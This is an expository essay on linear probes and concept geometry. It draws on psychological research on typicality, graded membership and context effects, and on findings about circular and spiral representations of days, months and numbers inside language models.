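In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for how much freedom extra dimensions give to a flat boundary. It applies to points in general position, which on a plane means that no three lie on one line, and in n dimensions means that no n + 1 lie on one hyperplane. There are 2^N ways to label N points "yes" or "no". The number of these that a flat boundary can produce is

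2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points on a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that are missing are the exactly-one category and its opposite. In three dimensions the sum gains another term, C(3, 3) = 1, and the total rises to 16.

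A flat boundary can produce every labelling of n + 1 points in n dimensions, provided the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. A probe has one weight for each dimension and one constant, so it has n + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring a score of exactly 1 at every "yes" point and −1 at every "no" point gives n + 1 linear equations in those n + 1 unknowns, and they have a solution because the points don't all lie on one hyperplane.

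If a layer produces 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. With 8,194 such points, it can still fit exactly half of the possible labellings.

Suppose an analyst trains a probe in such a layer on 30 photos of stripes and 30 random photos, which can be enough for a CAV. A perfect fit to those 60 photos is almost no evidence, because the probe could have fitted random labels just as well. The analyst has to test the probe on new photos. A probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on these, so a score of 95% on 200 new photos would be strong evidence that the layer carries information about stripes, or about something that occurs with stripes in those photos. The new photos should also include other kinds of image, because a concept direction that works on one kind of image may not work on another.

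### Separable in the model but not in human terms

If a probe passes such a test, the layer's coordinates include whatever combination of features the concept needs. The boundary may be flat in those coordinates but not in the features people use to describe the concept, as in the earlier example of orange. People's success with Type II categories doesn't count against linear probes, because a nonlinear step in the network can make such a category separable by a flat boundary.

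The difference matters to an analyst who translates activations into a list of human concepts and then tries to build other concepts from that list. For example, a network that reads interviews might have a layer that encodes whether the speaker answers "yes", whether the speaker believes "yes", and the product of the two. Separate linear probes for the answer and the belief could both be perfect, yet no weighted sum of their scores would identify the insincere answers. A probe trained on the layer's activations to detect insincere answers could find them, because it could also use the product. An analyst with only the first two scores could wrongly conclude that the layer has no linear code for insincerity.

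## Graded membership and the effect of context

In the experiments on flat boundaries, every item had a correct category. Outside the laboratory, people hesitate over whether a rug is furniture, disagree over whether chess is a sport, and apply the same word differently in different settings. This behavior is relevant to two of the assumptions behind a vector space of human concepts: that membership rises steadily along a direction, and that the direction is the same in every context.

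### Typicality, membership and disagreement

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. In ratings Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, students gave robins an average of 1.02 as birds, penguins 4.53 and bats 6.15, on a scale from 1 for the best examples to 7 for the worst. Degree of membership is how far something belongs to the category. A penguin is a much worse example than a robin, but it is just as much a bird. Typicality and membership can depend on quite different criteria. Hampton (1998) illustrates this with grandmothers in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whereas a typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies.

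Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against treating disagreement between people as a measure of graded membership. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, it doesn't follow that chess is a sport to degree 0.6. Each person may be unsure and say yes six times in ten, or 60% may firmly believe that it is a sport while the rest firmly believe that it isn't.

Asking people twice helps tell these possibilities apart. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students make 540 decisions, such as whether an apple is a fruit, in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their minds. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report that overall, 17% of answers differed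 from the majority's and 12% changed after a month. A replication found 19% and 10%.

These figures show that some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people. If everyone were equally uncertain about an item, each person would give the minority answer with the same probability p, independently in each session, and would change their answer between sessions with probability 2p(1 − p). Since p is at most 0.5, this is never less than p. Answers would therefore change at least as often as they differed from the majority's, but they changed less often.

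Verheyen and his co-authors investigated why people change their answers. A person may require a different amount of evidence. For example, someone who thinks sport means physical effort may count hiking as a sport on one day and not on another. A person may also switch criteria. Someone who was thinking of effort may start to think of competition, which favours chess and darts over hiking. In a linear score w·x + b, the first change affects the constant b and the second affects the weights w.

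They asked 60 students about 132 items twice, a month apart, and fitted a statistical model that divided the students judging each category into two groups with different criteria. Answers changed 16% of the time for ordinary categories such as fish and tools, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Between sessions, 73% of the students switched groups in at least one of the six categories. Some of these switches may be noise, since the model based each placement on only 20 or 24 answers. Still, the result suggests that even one person's concept of a sport may not correspond to a single direction.

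### How membership can depend on typicality

The difference between robins and penguins has led some theorists to conclude that typicality and membership come from separate mental processes. Hampton replies that one underlying quantity, similarity to the concept, could produce both. Typicality could keep rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a borderline region, rises through that region, and then stays at 1. He offers a formula for such a curve. If the borderline runs from L to H, with its midpoint at 0.5, membership at a similarity of S is

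2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half, and 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half.

With L = 4 and H = 8, for example, a similarity of 5 gives a membership of 0.125 and a similarity of 7 gives 0.875. Items with similarities of 8 and 10 both have a membership of 1, even though the second is more typical.

Hampton plotted the share of people who accepted each item as a category member against the item's typicality, using 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study. The data fit an S-shaped curve quite well, with some systematic exceptions. For instance, unfamiliar items received lower typicality ratings than their acceptance rates would suggest, and looking like a category member raised an item's typicality more than its chance of acceptance.

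A case devised by Lance Rips seems to separate similarity from membership more sharply. He asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Across a set of such cases, 69% of people said the object was more similar to the member of the fixed category, like the coin, but 63% said it was more likely to belong to the variable one, like the pizza. Hampton points out that the two categories may have different thresholds, because a coin has to match its prototype much more closely than a pizza does. That would explain the result while still basing membership on similarity, but it would also mean that an object doesn't always belong to the category it is more similar to, as the nearest-prototype rule assumes it does.

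Many probes have a similar pair of outputs. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, converts the score s into a probability, eˢ/(1 + eˢ). A score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 6 becomes 0.998, so the probability levels off while the score continues to rise. Training on yes-or-no labels makes the probability an estimate of how likely the label "yes" is, so it shouldn't be read as degree of membership, even if the score is read as typicality. A blurry photo of a zebra might get 0.6 because the blur hides the stripes, but 0.6 doesn't measure how striped the zebra is. An analyst who makes a grading claim therefore has to choose between typicality and membership before collecting people's judgements.

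### Scores that rise and scores that peak

Even a probe trained on typicality ratings may have the wrong shape, because its score keeps rising beyond the prototype, as the stripe probe's did. Suppose we measure the closeness of an activation x to a prototype p by minus the squared distance:

−|x − p|² = 2p·x − |p|² − |x|².

The first term on the right is linear in x, and the second is a constant. Only the last term, which depends on the length of x, makes the score peak.

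If every activation has the same length r, the last term is also constant, and the two kinds of score rank activations in the same order. Suppose the prototype is (3, 4) and every activation has length 5. The activation (4, 3) has a linear score p·x of 24 and a squared distance from the prototype of 2. The activation (5, 0) has a linear score of 15 and a squared distance of 20. The prototype has the highest linear score, 25, and a squared distance of 0.

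This condition is realistic for some activations, because many language models rescale each activation to roughly a standard length before the next layer uses it. Analysts often take activations from before that step, but they can rescale these activations themselves if they want the two scores to agree.

The probe also has to point towards the prototype. A probe built from the difference between two groups usually points away from the other group as well. If the prototype is (3, 4) and the contrasting prototype is (5, 0), the difference is (−2, 4), and the highest-scoring activation of length 5 is about (−2.2, 4.5). That activation is 5.3 units from the prototype, further than the contrasting prototype is. The probe's highest-scoring images may therefore be caricatures of the concept rather than typical examples.

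For some concepts, a score that keeps rising is correct. Hampton discusses "hot", "giant" and "bully", examples from Osherson and Smith, who argue that typicality has no upper limit for such concepts. A more aggressive person is a more typical bully, so the score should not peak at an average level of aggression. Hampton makes the same point about high notes on a piano. Everyone agrees that the top two notes are both high, but one is higher.

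Psychologists call the endpoint of such a scale an ideal. The ideal food to eat on a diet has zero calories, though few real foods come close. Lawrence Barsalou compared ideals with other sources of typicality in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985). Resemblance to the average member predicted typicality in ordinary categories, but not in categories defined by a goal. Closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in both, as did how often people encountered something as a member of the category. A linear score can therefore capture part of typicality in ordinary categories too, but not the part that peaks at the average member.

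### Typicality that shifts with the setting

The same experiments suggest that typicality depends on more than the item and the category. Barsalou gave people descriptions of imaginary individuals, listing how often each did five things, such as jogging or reading a newspaper. Scott (2003) recounts in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* that some people learned the individuals belonged to two groups, physical education teachers and current events teachers, and rated typicality by how often each individual jogged or read the newspaper. Others learned that the groups were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers", and rated the same individuals by overall resemblance to the group.

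A sentence can also change which members of a category seem typical. Roth and Shoben found that after reading about two secretaries drinking a beverage during their mid-morning break, people rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than they did without it. In another experiment, people were quicker to read that Mary was fond of ducks if they had first read that she saw a bird swimming than if they had read that she saw a bird on a telephone wire. Barsalou found that changing people's point of view was enough to change their ratings. American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks as highly typical from what they took to be a Chinese one.

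Barsalou also found that people agreed less about typicality than Rosch's work had suggested. In 20 groups, the average correlation between two people's ratings was between 0.30 and 0.60. People's ratings correlated with their own earlier ratings at about 0.80 for most of the delays he tried. Rosch had measured agreement between group averages, which is much higher than agreement between individuals. If any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.45, the averages of two groups of 50 should have a correlation of about 50 × 0.45/(1 + 49 × 0.45), or 0.98. A probe fitted to average ratings may therefore match them very closely even though they describe few individuals well.

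Barsalou concluded that people assemble concepts as they need them rather than retrieving fixed ones from memory. Scott doubts this, because someone who rates coffee after reading about the secretaries may be judging a new concept, "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", while "beverage" stays the same. He also notes that when people changed their own ratings, it was mostly for items of intermediate typicality, where a rating scale leaves the most room to vary. In his own experiment, 31 students saw items one at a time, mixed with items from other categories, so that they couldn't work out what a category meant from a list of its members. Scott reports that the results supported stable concepts. But the effects that most need explaining came from changing the sentence or point of view, whereas his experiment changed the neighbouring items.

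A linear explanation faces a similar problem whichever side of the dispute is right. An analyst needs a direction for each version of the concept if the concept itself changes, or for the new concept if people build one for the occasion and the original stays stable. In both cases, the analyst must know the setting to determine what score coffee should get for "beverage".

Some effects of context require only a new threshold. In 1973, William Labov published experiments in which people named drawings of cup-like vessels. People were more likely to call wider vessels "bowls", with no sharp line between cups and bowls. When they imagined a vessel full of mashed potatoes, they began calling it a bowl at a smaller width. Width counted towards "bowl" in both settings, so the direction could stay the same while the threshold changed. "Big" works similarly. If a probe for size gives an average ant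 1, a big ant 2, a small elephant 8 and an average elephant 10, no single threshold picks out the big things, but 1.5 for ants and 11 for elephants would.

### Grey hair and grey clouds

Context also changes which things people judge to be alike. In *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, Medin and Shoben (1988) showed 46 students sets of three phrases, each pairing a different adjective with the same noun, and asked which two phrases in each set were most similar. For hair, 73% chose white and grey, and 27% chose grey and black. For clouds, the figures were 43% and 57%.

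A fixed lightness direction can't reproduce this reversal. Put white at 0, grey at g and black at 1. Suppose the vector for "grey hair" is the vector for "hair" plus the vector for "grey". The difference between grey hair and white hair is then

(hair + grey) − (hair + white) = grey − white.

The noun cancels, so grey and white are the same distance apart for clouds as for hair. Making colour more important for one noun multiplies both distances, g and 1 − g, by the same number, so the smaller distance stays smaller.

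The evidence for the famous contrast between hair and clouds is weak. The percentages correspond to 11 of 15 students for hair and 6 of 14 for clouds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast between hair and bears is clearer, since 77% of students chose grey and black for bears. The evidence for the general finding is much stronger. In 13 of the 16 sets of adjectives, the noun shifted people's choices by at least 20 percentage points. For example, brass and gold were the most popular pair for railings, while gold and silver were the most popular for coins.

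### Combining concepts

The noun cancels because the model combines concepts by addition. Under a stricter rule, something belongs to a combined category only if it belongs to both parts. Hampton reported in 1988 that people often break this rule, accepting an item in the combined category after rejecting it from one of the parts. For example, they may deny that chess is a sport but accept it as a sport that is also a game.

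Adding scores can explain this. Suppose the threshold for each concept is 0, and chess scores −1 as a sport and 3 as a game. A rule that requires both scores to pass the threshold excludes chess, but the sum is 2, which passes. Psychologists call this effect overextension, and it is evidence against combining two probes with a logical "and" and some evidence for adding their scores. But an unrestricted sum includes too much. A card game that scored 6 as a game and −5 as a sport would also pass, although it falls much further below the threshold for sport than chess does.

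A brown apple is a poor example of an apple but a good example of a brown apple, so an object can be more typical of a combined concept than of one of its parts. Smith and Osherson's modification model accounts for this by giving each noun a set of dimensions, with "votes" for the possible values of each. In Medin and Shoben's illustration, "apple" has 25 colour votes for red and 5 for green. An adjective moves all the votes on its dimension to the value it names and gives that dimension more weight. For "brown apple", all 30 colour votes go to brown, and the weight of colour doubles from 1 to 2.

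The model then compares an object with the modified concept using a version of Tversky's formula, in which matching votes raise similarity and mismatching votes lower it. If a brown apple has 30 votes for brown, its colour contributes −60 to its similarity to "apple", because 30 votes on each side fail to match. It contributes 30 × 2 = 60 to its similarity to "brown apple" and −120 to its similarity to "red apple".

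The model changes only the dimension that the adjective names, and Medin and Shoben showed that this isn't enough. They collected the following average ratings of typicality for spoons:

| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

If typicality were the sum of a contribution from size and a contribution from material, the two diagonals of the table would have the same total, but they total 14.58 and 7.12. Large wooden spoons and small metal spoons are the typical ones, which is the exactly-one pattern that no flat boundary can separate. Rescaling the ratings wouldn't make them additive, because wood makes a large spoon more typical and a small spoon less typical. Medin and Shoben found similar violations for 19 of 20 nouns, though they had chosen the nouns because their properties tend to go together.

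Adding vectors could still reproduce the pattern for spoons if typicality peaked at a prototype. But "large" and "wooden" would then have to move a spoon in opposing directions, leaving it near the prototype. That seems wrong, since both suggest a spoon for cooking.

Another experiment by Medin and Shoben showed that a property can be equally true of two concepts but more important to one of them. Bananas and boomerangs are both curved, but people consider being curved more important for a boomerang. Giving both concepts the same perfect score for "curved" would not capture this difference.

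Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho note in *Categorization and Concepts* that Hampton had some success predicting how well an object fits a combined concept from how well it fits the parts. The parts determine much of the combined meaning, but interactions between them and knowledge of the world also contribute. A sum of concept vectors is therefore a reasonable first guess at a combination, but it needs to be checked against judgements of the combination itself.

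### Similarity in a stated respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the trouble lay in the idea of similarity. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we may not know what she means until she explains that both are keen chess players.

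In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take the objection seriously. They cite Barsalou's finding that people judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when thinking of them as pets than when given no particular context. Judgements also depend on knowledge, as when beginners in physics sort problems by surface features and experts sort them by the underlying principle. Even the type of distance may vary, since one study found that instructions could determine whether city-block or Euclidean distance fitted people's judgements better.

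They think that comparing two things helps to select the respects in which people compare them. A five-year-old who hears that a cloud is like a sponge typically explains that both are round and fluffy, whereas an adult says that both hold water and release it later. If such choices follow regular patterns, psychologists can study them, and similarity can still explain other things.

An analyst who makes a structure claim therefore has to specify in what respect two concepts are being compared, as well as in what order. The distance between a model's vectors for "snake" and "raccoon" can't match both the similarity judgements people make without a context and those they make when thinking about pets.

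### Whether context selects from a stable space

A defender of conceptual spaces can accept all this and keep the space. Context might change only the attention weights, as in Nosofsky's model, while the points stay where they are. The squared distance between x and y in context c would be

d² = w₁(c)(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(c)(x₂ − y₂)² + …

Each colour can have one coordinate for lightness, one for old age and one for bad weather. White is then at (0, 1, 0), grey at (0.5, 1, 1) and black at (1, 0, 1). For hair, weighting the coordinates by (1, 1, 0) puts white and grey 0.5 apart, and grey and black about 1.12 apart. For clouds, weights of (1, 0, 1) reverse the two distances. Stretching or deleting coordinates is a linear operation, so the explanation is linear within each context, but no single linear map gives the right distances in both.

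Medin and Shoben accept an explanation of this kind for brass, gold and silver, because colour plausibly matters more for railings and value for coins, but they think it too limited to explain the rest of their results. People may find cotton and nylon underwear similar because both are common and woollen underwear isn't. Black and grey clouds are alike because both accompany storms, and it is odd to give the colour grey a coordinate for bad weather when grey hair has nothing to do with rain. Yearsley and colleagues' objection to shifting attention also applies here, unless something other than the judgements fixes the weights.

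Semantic projection provides one way to fix them. In 2022, Gabriel Grand and others tested whether word vectors that give each word a single position could reproduce judgements in different respects. They drew a line from words like "small" to words like "big", and calculated how far along it each animal lay. If a is the starting point and b the end, the position of x is

(x − a)·(b − a)/|b − a|.

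A line from "safe" to "dangerous" orders the same animals differently. Dolphins and alligators, for instance, are similar in size but not in danger. The positions matched people's ratings across a range of categories and features, although the word vectors did not change.

This is the best support for the defender's reply, because the words at the ends of the line determine the respect before anyone looks at the ratings. It is also direct evidence for some grading claims. But the researcher has to name the respect first, such as size, and the method doesn't explain why a noun like "cloud" makes people attend to the weather. It also gives each word one position, so the meaning of "grey" can't vary with its noun.

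A language model's activation for a word or description changes with context, so researchers can test whether the relations among concepts remain stable. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B a few definitions paired with the words they define, followed by a new definition whose word it had to supply. They recorded the model's representation of each new concept and calculated how similar every pair of concepts was, then repeated the process with different example definitions.

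The pattern of similarities became more stable as the number of examples increased. Its correlation with the pattern from 120 examples was 0.800 after one example and 0.970 after 24. Accuracy at supplying the word rose from 79.5% to 89.5% over the same range. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a conceptual structure that doesn't depend on context.

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The "context" consisted of definitions of other concepts, and each new definition made clear which concept it described. This is more like asking people about birds after they have read unrelated dictionary entries than asking them about a bird on a telephone wire. The result suggests that the model has a stable default arrangement of concepts, though the arrangement might still differ in a particular sentence.

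Stable similarities also don't guarantee stable directions. Suppose two concepts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one context, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The distance between them is 2 in both contexts, but a probe with weights (1, 0), trained in the first, gives both concepts a score of 0 in the second. A researcher can find out whether a probe transfers only by training it in one context and testing it in another. The vision models described earlier often lacked a shared direction for "three" across digits and fingers, which shows that a probe can fail this test even for a concept that people apply in the same way in both cases.

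Steering a model by adding the same vector to every activation assumes that a concept has the same direction in all contexts. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, instead make small changes to the weights that determine which earlier words a model draws on and what it takes from them. These changes stay fixed after training, but the shift they produce in the activations varies with the text. At each point of intervention, the direct shift lies within a subspace of few dimensions, and the context determines how those dimensions are mixed. This resembles the defender's view that context selects from a stable space, although later layers can make the shift more complicated.

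On AxBench, which tests whether a model can express a given concept while still following instructions, MetaSteer outscored the best earlier method on all six models. The margin was large for one small Llama model (1.62 against 0.97) and slight for one Qwen model (1.59 against 1.53). On a test of personality traits, MetaSteer scored higher on three models and lower on the other three. The best earlier method on AxBench was a written prompt, so these scores don't show that a varying direction beats a fixed one.

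A more relevant comparison is between MetaSteer's average shift for each concept and the fixed vector that an ordinary steering method would add, which agreed more closely for some concepts than for others. Jafari and colleagues caution that a poor match doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. The comparison also concerns changing a model's output, so a probe might still transfer well across contexts even if steering needed a different vector in each.

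The colour example shows how a probe could transfer from one noun to another even if a claim about structure is false. Suppose a model gives each phrase its own position, with coordinates for shade (from 0 for white to 1 for black), old age and bad weather. White, grey and black hair are at (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and white, grey and black clouds are at (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate measures shade correctly for both nouns. But changing white to grey moves hair by (0.5, 0, 0) and clouds by (0.5, 0, 1), and these vectors are about 63 degrees apart. An analyst who took the hair vector as the meaning of "grey" and added it to a white cloud would get the right shade but the wrong value for bad weather.

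## Circular and curved representations inside models

A probe for "striped" or "beverage" tests whether, or to what degree, a single concept is present. Other concepts, such as the day of the week, have several values in a fixed order. Language models often represent such values along a curve, which may close into a circle or wind into a spiral. Researchers call these shapes manifolds, a term for curves and surfaces that may bend but look flat up close.

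### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day about 51 degrees further around.

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

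Monday's two neighbours, Tuesday and Sunday, both have an x-coordinate of 0.62, so the x-coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Tilting the direction by 10 degrees towards Tuesday gives every day a different value, but the days then come out in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No single direction gives the calendar order, because the value along any direction rises round one half of the circle and falls round the other.

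Detecting a particular day is still easy. Monday is the only day with x above 0.8, and every other day has its own direction, pointing from the centre to that day. Each day scores 1 along its own direction, and no other day scores more than 0.62 along it, so seven linear probes can identify all seven days. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can also pick out any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend. It can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because no single arc contains only those days.

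Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday also causes a problem, because halfway along, the activation carries little information about which day it is. The midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), is only 0.22 from the centre, where all seven probes score 0. Tuesday and Wednesday score highest at the midpoint, but only 0.20 each, compared with 1 for a day on the circle. Steering around the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, each with a score of 1.

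The two routes also give different distances. Around the circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in a straight line it is only about 2.25 times as far.

### Testing whether a feature splits into parts

A researcher can plot any two unrelated directions on a plane, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together. Dog breeds would fit the second case if each breed had its own axis.

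The weekday circle can't be split into two independent coordinates. When x is 1, y must be 0, but when x is −0.22, y can be 0.97 or −0.97, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. The circle also can't be split into coordinates that are mostly active at different times, because one coordinate isn't usually 0 when the other is active.

Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The first is the least information that one axis gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. The seven days of the week lie on a circle, and a line meets a circle at most twice, so a very narrow band can cover at most two of them.

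To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and tested the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. Mistral 7B, a newer model, had circles for days and months.

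Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers trained a linear map from activations to the circle, moved an activation from one day's point to another's, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

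This is convincing evidence that some features have more than one dimension, but weaker evidence that such features are common. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

### Number spirals and calendar sums

Numbers keep increasing while their last digits repeat, so 27 is larger than 17 but ends in the same digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three language models represent both patterns in a spiral, or helix. The paper describes the position of a number a with nine coordinates: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a period of 10, the coordinates are cos(2πa/10) and sin(2πa/10), which put 7, 17 and 27 at the same point on a circle, while the coordinate a separates them.

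On such a circle, a model can add by rotating. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The two angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

To test whether the model GPT-J uses the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the point for the right number on the fitted spiral. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual activation and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms. Using the nine strongest patterns in the activations, found by a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13. These patterns did better than the spiral on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5,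 so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the spiral leaves out.

The spiral fits linear explanations quite well. A probe can read a number's size from the straight coordinate, which supports a grading claim. Another probe can tell even numbers from odd ones using the cosine with period 2, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by moving round a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from months to sums, produced the expected number in over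 60% of trials, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with one about twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum in 63% of trials, which shows that the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the word for the starting day or month. The circle of months is present at that word and encodes which month the question mentions. But at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had emerged by layer 18. The circles in use at layer 18 had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. So although the model contains a calendar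 circle, it does not reason by going round the calendar, as a person might.

### Where the curves come from

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how distances along a curve could match distances between the values of a concept. They assume that each value has its own point on the curve, that nearby values have nearby points, and that each point is a vector of length 1. They also assume that, over short distances, cosine similarity falls with the distance d between two values in the same way everywhere. For small d, this gives

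cosine ≈ 1 − kd²,

where k is a constant. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine, which is about 2kd². The distance is therefore about √(2k) × d. Dividing a long route into many tiny steps and adding them up gives

length along the curve = √(2k) × length of the route between the values.

Distance along the curve matches the time between two dates, however much the curve bends. Two dates six months apart may have vectors that are close in a straight line, but the distance between them along the curve will still correspond to six months.

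Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2 in nearly chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99). In OpenAI's text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, colour names form a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. These results are encouraging for claims that models represent concepts geometrically. But the researchers took the distances between years from the calendar and those between colours from the colour wheel, not from people's judgements of similarity.

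The curves also bend more than necessary. The weekday circle is usually drawn in two dimensions, but in Mistral 7B it also bends through a third. Modell and colleagues suggest that this lets later layers extract more information from the curve with fixed weights. Similarly, in the earlier "orange" example, adding the coordinate t² let a linear probe detect a band in the middle of a scale. With enough bending, a linear probe could even pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the seven days occupy six dimensions and don't all lie on one hyperplane, a flat boundary can separate any set of days from the rest.

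*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for some circles, based on which words appear together. In text, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. When they extracted the main patterns in the data for the twelve months, the months formed a circle, even though the researchers had not yet trained any network.

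Prieto and colleagues then trained small networks to compress these lists of words and rebuild them. A network with fewer dimensions than words can't give every word a direction at right angles to all the others, so the words interfere with one another. They show that this interference, which researchers had mostly treated as noise, can help when words occur together, because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". The network's vectors for the months formed a circle, yet a linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is perfect). Each month had its own direction, and the overlaps between those directions formed the circle. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared.

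On this account, much of the curved geometry is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. However, the evidence comes from small networks that compress lists of words. Even in one of these networks, which had 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a lenient test of linear decoding, while 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear step.

Co-occurrence also can't explain every geometric representation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. They showed it each pair only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network still learned a map, and linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The shape came from the task here, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to work out directions.

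Another possible source of curvature is the need to compare one domain with others. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used a small Gemma model to compute vectors for 18 water-related concepts, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees. The model had no shared "warmer" direction. The move from icy to boiling water and the corresponding move from 1 °C to 100 °C pointed in almost unrelated directions, as corresponding moves generally did (their average cosine was 0.07). But the model arranged the two domains similarly. The pattern of similarities among the water moves had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the pattern among the temperature moves, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

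Cowley and colleagues suggest that a domain may bend because it has to match the arrangement of several others at once, though they haven't tested this directly. They also cite a study of counting by Gurnee and others, in which a model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, line up two distant manifolds before the model compares them.

### Steering along the curve

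If a model represents concepts along curves, steering should work better along a curve than across it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

1. They recorded activations at layer 28 and averaged them over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day, month, letter or age.
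2. They fitted a smooth curve through these points, in calendar, alphabetical or numerical order. This is the activation manifold.
3. They recorded the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer, took square roots so that ordinary distances between lists of probabilities would be meaningful, and fitted a second curve through the averages. This is the behaviour manifold.
4. For every pair of points, they compared the distance in activation space with the distance along the behaviour manifold.
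5. They steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation manifold or in a straight line, and measured how far the resulting probabilities strayed from the behaviour manifold.

| | Correlation with behaviour: along the curve | Correlation with behaviour: straight line | Straying when steering: along the curve | Straying when steering: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
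| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
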